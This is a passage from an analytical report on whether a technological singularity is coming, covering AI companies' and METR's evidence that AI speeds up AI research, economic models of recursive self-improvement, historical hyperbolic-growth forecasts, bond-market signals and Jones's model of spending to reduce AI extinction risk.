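The estimates in the previous section come from decades when people did the research. During 2026, AI companies published figures on how much of their research AI now does, and one company let outsiders examine its records. AI can speed up its own development without starting an intelligence explosion, so besides the size of the speed-up, it matters whether progress would keep accelerating if the companies stopped adding people and computers.

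### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most on this question. The first four rows below come from its article *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The last row comes from its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, which Reuters covered that month in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

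| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's new code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| New code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (spring 2026) |
| Speed-up Claude achieved on a small training program | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher had | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
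| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The code figures measure quantity, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share of code written by AI also depends on which code one counts. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of that kind.

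Speeding up the training program is a better test of research skill, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But someone else set the goal and the rules, and the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the program was at the start.

Choosing the next step in research comes closer to judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude compare Claude's suggested next step with the researcher's. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging copy preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

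The 26% figure covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

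Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

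In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a less defined task, which was to investigate the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the agents did well when they could measure their success with a score and poorly when an expert had to judge the result.

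### Why writing most of the code need not double the pace

Suppose a research project takes 50 days. The researcher spends 10 of them writing code, 25 waiting for experiments to finish, and 15 deciding what to try and checking the results. If AI writes all the code instantly, the project still takes 40 days, so it runs only 1.25 times as fast.

Now suppose AI does 80% of all the work instantly, including most of the waiting and checking, and the rest stays as slow as before. Ten days remain, so the project runs at most five times faster. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole runs

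1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With p at 80% and s at 10, the answer is about 3.6. This is the limit behind Thorstad's bottleneck argument. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Claude produces code faster than people can review it, so reviewing has become a bottleneck.

The limit depends on the share of the work that AI can't yet speed up, and that share can shrink. If AI took over half of the remaining 20%, the limit would rise from fivefold to tenfold, and if it did 99% of the work, the limit would be a hundredfold. A small speed-up today could therefore be followed by a very large one if AI learns to do the last few parts. But greater intelligence may not shorten some of those parts at all, such as waiting for a large model to train.

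### How long a task can AI finish?

METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours that spring. Anthropic calculates that the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

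METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the January update more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but only to 31. Most of the tasks are in software, where a model can check its own work. Success half the time is also a low standard for unsupervised research. The three-hour result mentioned earlier was for Mythos Preview at 80% reliability.

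The horizon is also poor evidence that AI is causing the progress. Its growth sped up in 2024, when Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Something other than automated research must have caused that change, and the same cause may explain part of the growth since.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR sent a team to Anthropic between August and October. The team examined benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, along with data on computing and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

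METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores gave a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall judgement was a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone.

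If 80% of the additional 0.9 is due to AI, then AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than the doubling in the headlines, and it fits what Anthropic reported in September in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in that card and about 1.7 in a later one. He thinks a naive extrapolation would put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. But METR explained that its 1.9 exceeds the earlier 1.7 because it added data from unreleased models, so part of the apparent rise comes from better data about the same period.

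The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Earlier Claude models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later improvement look too large, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that tasks with clear answers may exaggerate the real improvement.

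Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

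Public data show steadier progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. Mowshowitz grants that, judging by public models alone, progress might have kept its old pace apart from a single jump in 2026. The case for a recent acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that only people inside one company have used.

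### What the staff believe

Anthropic's researchers report much larger gains than METR measured. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of them, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the best internal model claimed an average of about twelve times as much in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

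METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) criticized a similar survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them, and a METR trial in 2025 found that it made experienced programmers slower. Even an accurate answer of twelve would mean only that each employee did her own tasks twelve times as fast. If the company still had to wait for computers, its research could only double in speed.

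### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Nine researchers, most of them economists, have tried to work out how strong the feedback needs to be. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour or computing. Their condition multiplies three quantities, which together trace one trip around the loop:

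(returns to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points from better algorithms) > 1.

The returns to research are the ratio r from the previous section. Research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. They measure ability with the Epoch index and estimate from past models that the third quantity is about 6.5, so tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 3).

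Nobody has measured the second quantity well. For the product to exceed 1, each point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To see how close the real figure might be, they assumed the staff's claim of a fourfold gain was correct. AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, and the best models had since gained about 16 points, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds seven points, which at that rate raises research effort about 1.9-fold. Keeping the loop going would take a threefold rise. The product is 0.56.

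By this calculation the loop is too weak, and the true figure is probably lower, since engineers overstate their gains and human labour is only part of research. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point seems to be growing. The result also depends on r, which Davidson and Houlden put between 0.4 and 3.6. If r were above about 1.8, 9% a point would already be enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

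Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the first calculation implies that less than a doubling would be enough. Different estimates of how much AI helps could explain the whole gap. If the true gain over those 16 points were 1.3- to 1.6-fold instead of fourfold, Cunningham and colleagues' formula would give roughly Naam's answer.

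Naam also argues that AI still automates only short pieces of research, and that each gain will require more computing and money than the last. The blogger Noah Smith sets out the replies in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* One is from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a claimed solution of one of the field's most famous problems. In both subjects, it helps to be persistent and willing to try thousands of ideas. But a computer can check a formal proof with little computing, while testing an idea for a new model may take weeks on expensive chips.

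That difference could end an acceleration early. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) expect agents to be good at improving prompts and the software around a model, because they can test changes quickly, and less good at improving the main stage of training. Suppose two parts of a system use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one. Even if that part no longer needed any computing, the whole system would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

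Cunningham and colleagues describe another possibility, in which AI rapidly improves at coding, mathematics and other easily checked work but not much at anything else. Good's loop would then be running, but it might not transform the world, in which case it would not count as a singularity in this report.

### What Hinton, Bengio and the laboratories' scientists claim

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, an Israeli news report, they argue that if AI becomes an expert at AI research, one organization could run the equivalent of millions of first-rate researchers, and progress could outrun governments'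 ability to understand or control it.

The researchers say an intelligence explosion may happen and ask governments to prepare for it through regular reporting by companies, independent auditors inside them, and limits on how fast models may improve. Their most definite forecast is that within the next few years AI may fully automate research projects that now take months. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026) reports that they derive a date of mid-2028 from extrapolations they call tentative.

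The signatures show that people with access to the laboratories' private results take the possibility seriously, though two of the best-known signatories work for companies that benefit from that belief. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts agreed that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, though an expert could agree with this and still think the chance is 2%.

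### How much should this change the odds?

AI already seems to contribute substantially to AI research in at least one leading company, which some sceptics doubted would happen before AI reached human level. But we would expect AI assistants to speed up research whether progress is heading for an intelligence explosion or will soon be limited by computing power and slow experiments, so the speed-up should change the odds between these outcomes only modestly.

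Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 2% chance of rapidly improving itself. She judges METR's findings to be twice as likely if rapid self-improvement is coming as if it is not. Her 2% then becomes about 4%, and her overall chance of rapid self-improvement this century rises from 1.6% to about 3%. Someone who started at 0.1% instead of 2% would end at 0.2%, and METR's findings alone shouldn't persuade him to go much higher.

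The calculations that find the loop too weak are better evidence about the next year or two than about the century, because they describe a period when people still choose the problems and judge the results. The forecaster's 2% is about what happens after AI can do those things too. Human labour would then no longer be scarce, but computers still might be. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the assessment.

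The pace of research would be more telling if AI did nearly all of a company's research. If the pace then stayed near double the old one, the limit would have to be computers or experiments rather than people, and she should cut her estimate sharply. If it reached ten times the old pace and was still rising without extra chips, she should raise her estimate by far more than METR's findings justify today.

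## Do economic history and financial markets point to a singularity?

METR's evidence covers a few years at one company. Other researchers have looked for signs of a singularity in population and output records going back thousands of years, and in bond prices, which depend partly on what investors expect over the next few decades.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is hyperbolic if its percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, instead of staying constant as in exponential growth. In the table below, one quantity grows exponentially and the other hyperbolically, and both start at 1 and double in the first 50 years.

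| Year | Exponential size | Yearly growth | Hyperbolic size | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.4% | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.8 | 1.4% | 4 | 4% |
| 90 | 3.5 | 1.4% | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 3.9 | 1.4% | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.4% | infinite | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity is 100/(100 − t), where t is the year. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's calculation about computing speed. The growth looks modest for most of the 100 years, and in year 90 the quantity is still only ten times its starting size.

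### Doomsday on a Friday

The best-known forecast of this kind was about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper published in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The population N becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. The date in the full title is Friday the 13th of that month, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

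Von Foerster and colleagues argued that growth per person rises as a human population gets larger, because people can communicate and form coalitions, and more people can cooperate better against hunger, disease and other dangers. Most biologists assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues had no direct evidence for their mechanism, but the formula missed their data by only about 7% on average. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

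When they ran the formula backwards, it dated the first human being to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | about 4 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

Accounts differ on when population left the curve, mostly because they measure different things. Yearly growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula required only 1.6% at the time, so the population at first ran ahead of the forecast. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s, roughly when actual growth fell below the required rate. Because of its head start, the population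 was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, so the forecast still looked good more than a decade after growth had fallen below the required rate.

When the day came last month, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact date had been a joke and that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The prediction's margin of error extends to 2032, but if the rest of the formula is unchanged, even that date implies more than 30 billion people today, about four times the actual number.

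The computer scientist Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objected to treating von Foerster's paper as a failed prophecy. The paper ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a way for society to hold its population steady, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But hardly anyone had fewer children because of the paper, so it deserves little credit for the decline.

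Researchers marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where AI was on many people's minds, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*. In a Spanish version of the same article, Ámbito's *Las predicciones apocalípticas tienen valor, incluso cuando se equivocan*, participants cite the thinning ozone layer as a case where a warning led governments to act. If a warning prevents a disaster, we can't infer much about whether the danger was real from the fact that the disaster didn't happen.

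### What broke the curve, and what could restore it

News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026) concludes that historical patterns are not universal laws. This is right, but the reason the pattern broke matters for AI. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, and better technology fed more people, who produced still more ideas. Then rich societies began having fewer children, so better technology no longer led to larger populations.

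The psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that a singularity was on its way until population growth stopped rising with wealth, and that AI could revive it. A richer company can buy more computers, and if those computers can do research, growth no longer depends on people having more children. This argument shows how hyperbolic growth could return, but it assumes human-level AI, so it is not evidence that human-level AI will arrive.

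Population growth may also never have followed a single curve. The physicist Yakovenko (2025) examined data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. He found one pattern of growth before about 1700 and a much faster one afterwards, and attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The later curve fits the data well from 1700 to 2000 and would become infinite in 2030, but the population has been below the curve since 2000.

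Yakovenko replaced the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, whereas the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. His formula fits the recent slowdown in population growth, but he chose its shape after seeing the slowdown, so it deserves little credit for the fit until it has predicted something correctly.

### Roodman's model of world output

A growth singularity in Hanson's sense concerns output, not population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 followed an even steeper curve, proportional to 1/(T − t)². Output follows this curve if population and output per person both grow hyperbolically towards the same date T. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years, for both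 population and economic series. It interprets the date as a change to a new kind of growth, which may already have begun.

David Roodman, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, built a more careful version in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Earlier modellers had fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as error. Roodman let chance affect growth at every moment, so that a lucky century could raise output and make later growth faster too. Leaving out the random part, his equation for the growth rate of world output Y is

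growth rate = s·Y^B + δ,

where s, B and δ are numbers estimated from the data. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output can become infinite at a finite date. Roodman fitted the equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and got a positive B. He then simulated many possible futures, and in half of them output became infinite by 2047.

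Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. He took it as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over long periods. When he added exhaustible natural resources to the model, a boom could end in collapse. He also noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

That last reservation has become more serious. On the 1/(T − t)² curve, output grows at a rate of 2/(T − t), so if it were to reach infinity in 2047, it should already be growing by about 10% a year. The IMF expects growth of 3.1% in 2026. World output grew faster than that in the 1960s, so the economy has been moving away from the curve for half a century.

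Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, questioned the data for ancient times in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Most figures for the ancient world are guesses, and many were produced by assuming smooth growth between a few uncertain points. He thought the record was consistent with long periods of slow growth and one great acceleration around the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko's break at 1700 gives this view some support. If Garfinkel is right, history shows that growth can jump to a much higher rate, but not that another jump is due.

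### Is the curve the start of an S?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, thinks all such curves level off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that growth in nature follows an S-shape, known as a logistic curve. A sunflower grows slowly, then quickly, then stops. The equation is

growth rate = a(1 − x/K),

where x is the size, K is the ceiling, and a is the growth rate when x is tiny. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% of its original rate, so an observer at that stage would find it very hard to distinguish the S from an exponential. Modis also fitted an S-curve to milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. It put the present near the middle, where change is fastest, which would mean that change is about to slow down.

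The milestones are weak evidence, because people remember recent events in more detail and so list more of them. The equation also has a problem, because the percentage growth rate on a logistic curve falls from the start, whereas world population grew at a rising percentage rate for thousands of years. A single logistic curve can't produce that, but several added together could, with farming and then industry each starting a faster one before the last had levelled off.

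Modis is surely right that a ceiling exists, but we can't use his equation to locate it until growth has slowed noticeably. A ceiling at twice today's output would rule out an economic singularity, while one at a million times today's output would allow changes as large as any Vinge imagined. Modis's argument refutes infinite growth, which hardly anyone defends, but is much weaker against a jump that lasts ten years and then stops.

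### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for present signs of acceleration instead of extrapolating a curve. He asked what the statistics should look like if computing were about to cause explosive growth.

Computing gets cheaper every year, but it can dominate the economy only if it can replace other things. If people respond to cheaper computing by spending a larger share of their income on it, the fastest-improving part of the economy grows in importance. If they spend the savings on rent and haircuts instead, the slower-improving parts determine overall growth. Similarly, in production, if machines replace workers easily, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and productivity should grow faster.

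| What Nordhaus tested, mostly on American data | Result |
|---|---|
| Does spending shift towards goods that computing makes cheaper? | No |
| Is productivity growth speeding up? | No |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | No |
| Are computers and software a rising share of all capital? | Yes |
| Is wage growth speeding up? | No |

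Extrapolating even the two trends that passed put the singularity about a century away. Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

His data end before the release of ChatGPT, and the two tests that passed then would probably pass more easily now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of American business output at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, and AI companies' spending on data centres has raised computers' share of new investment. Productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s, but no faster than during the internet boom around 2000, and overall American growth is still ordinary.

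These tests would give warning of a gradual takeover by machines, but little or no warning of an explosion that started inside AI research, because that research is a tiny part of GDP and its effects on output could come years later. An economist who ran the tests in 1770 would have seen hardly any sign of the Industrial Revolution.

### If people expected riches or death, would they save?

Unlike statistics about the past, bond prices depend on what people think will happen. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.

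Suppose a woman of forty is deciding whether to put $1,000 into a bond that matures in thirty years. If she expects AI to make everyone fabulously rich by then, another thousand dollars will hardly matter to her at seventy, so she would rather spend it now. If she expects AI to kill everyone, she should also spend it now. In both cases she will lend only at a higher interest rate. If many people think like her, rates rise across the whole economy. In a standard model,

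real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of death,

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and expected growth of 1.5%, the rate is 2.5%. If people expect growth of 10%, it is 11%. If they expect ordinary growth but see a 3% yearly risk that AI will kill everyone, it is 5.5%.

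The argument's strength is that hopes and fears about AI push real interest rates in the same direction, so they can't cancel out. The three economists also compared countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth.

When they wrote, thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds paid about 1.5% above inflation. By the end of 2025 the figure was roughly 2.5%. Expectations about AI might explain some of the rise, but heavy government borrowing and the Federal Reserve's smaller bond holdings are more ordinary explanations. Long-term real rates were around 4% in 2000, when very few investors were thinking about superhuman machines.

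In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by examining American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect a singularity sooner. In the standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

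There are reasons for caution about this surprising result. There were few major releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks. Investors also knew most of the models were coming, so yields could fall if an impressive model was slightly worse than they had expected. The study measures changes in opinion around particular dates, so it would miss a belief that grew steadily between releases.

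### Why rates might stay low anyway

The woman in the example expects everyone to get rich. If she expects AI to take her job and enrich only people who own shares, she should save as much as she can while she still has a salary. Saving like this pushes interest rates down. If some people expect to share the riches and others expect to be left behind, rates could stay about where they were, even if everyone expects a singularity.

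Investors might also be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that anyone who disagreed with the market could profit by betting on higher rates. But such a bet might take decades to pay off, and few fund managers can lose money for that long and keep their jobs. Nobody could collect the winnings if AI killed everyone. Investors have misjudged AI before. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, rose more than tenfold between January 2023 and the end of 2025, so in early 2023 investors had badly underestimated demand for its products. Missing a singularity would be a far larger mistake, but demand for Nvidia's chips was also much easier to predict.

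### Could a one percent chance show up in prices?

Even if investors were perfectly informed, a 1% chance of a singularity would be too small to detect in bond yields. According to the interest-rate argument, a thirty-year bond is worth almost nothing to its owner if a singularity makes her rich beyond need or kills her, and keeps its usual value otherwise. A chance p of a singularity within thirty years therefore lowers the bond's price by at most the fraction p. Spread over thirty years, that loss raises the yearly yield by at most −ln(1 − p)/30.

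| Chance of a singularity within 30 years | Largest rise in the real yield |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 0.96 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |

Long-term yields often move by 0.05 percentage points in a day for no identifiable reason. A 1% chance spread evenly over the rest of the century would be even harder to detect, because only about 0.4 percentage points of it would fall within the life of the bond, adding little more than 0.01 percentage points to the yield.

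Low real rates are therefore reasonable evidence that most investors in 2023 did not give a singularity by the early 2050s a 50% chance, since such a belief could have added more than two percentage points to a yield of only 1.5%. But they are not evidence that investors put the chance below 1%, because an investor who gave it 1% would pay almost exactly the same price for the bond as one who was certain it would never happen.

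## How much research spending would a one percent chance justify?

A chance too small to show up in bond prices can still justify a lot of spending, because governments regularly pay to avoid small risks of death. Tegmark gave no reason why a 1% chance would justify spending 1% of GDP. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has since come closest to giving one, although he started from the risk that AI kills everyone rather than the chance of a singularity.

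### The price of a one percent risk

The $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a statistical life reflects what people accept for taking small risks, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. If 1,000 workers each accept an extra $10,000 to take a job with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this value to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000, to the average American. That is more than a year's GDP per head, which was about $85,000, because avoiding the risk protects all her remaining years, perhaps forty. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP per head a year.

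Jones also compared AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. He didn't want to rely on this comparison, since nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that people could see who was dying of Covid and what the precautions cost, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy.

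The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If spending can remove only part of it, or none, the right amount is lower.

### How the model works

In Jones's model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety for T years. AI then either kills everyone or doesn't. If she spends a share x of her income on safety, and everyone else does the same, the risk of extinction is

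δ(x) = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φ(1 − ξ)^(Tx).

The exponent Tx is the total amount spent, measured in years of GDP. For example, spending 10% of GDP each year for ten years adds up to one year's GDP.

| Quantity | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
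| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value of life | What an average American's remaining life is worth | $10 million | $5–15 million |

In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and each year's GDP spent removes half of the removable risk that remains. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625%.

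A forty-year-old will have only thirty years left when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the value of her life to $7.5 million. After a small discount for the delay, that is about 120 times her yearly consumption. He also assumes that an extra dollar of consumption is worth more to her as she spends more of her income on safety. If she spent half her income on it, that dollar would be worth four times as much to her. She should keep adding to safety spending until another dollar spent on it would do her only as much good as a dollar of consumption.

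Jones circulated the working paper in March 2025, and the University of Chicago Press published it as a chapter. He changed the period of danger from the next decade in the working paper's abstract to the next "decade or two" in the published one. In both abstracts, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

### What it recommends

These are some of the working paper's results, most of which change one assumption and keep the others at the baseline.

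| Case | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% |

The last case also counts one future generation, the same size as the present one. Jones values each of those future lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, because they would start from birth. Including them triples what is at stake. The other cases give future people no weight.

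Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the extinction risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson writes that the model suggests spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones said it is straightforward to justify a smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion.

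### Adding up the bill

The baseline result looks much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person, and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth $7.5 million, that reduction is worth about $25,000 per person. Even eliminating the 1% risk would be worth only $75,000, so nobody who values their life as Jones does should agree to spend this much.

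The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Each period in the model covers ten years of income, so spending a share x of a period's income costs 10x years of income. But Jones measures the value of a life in single years of consumption. The formula therefore includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

The same problem appears in his rule for when to spend nothing, which is

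ξT × WTP < 1.

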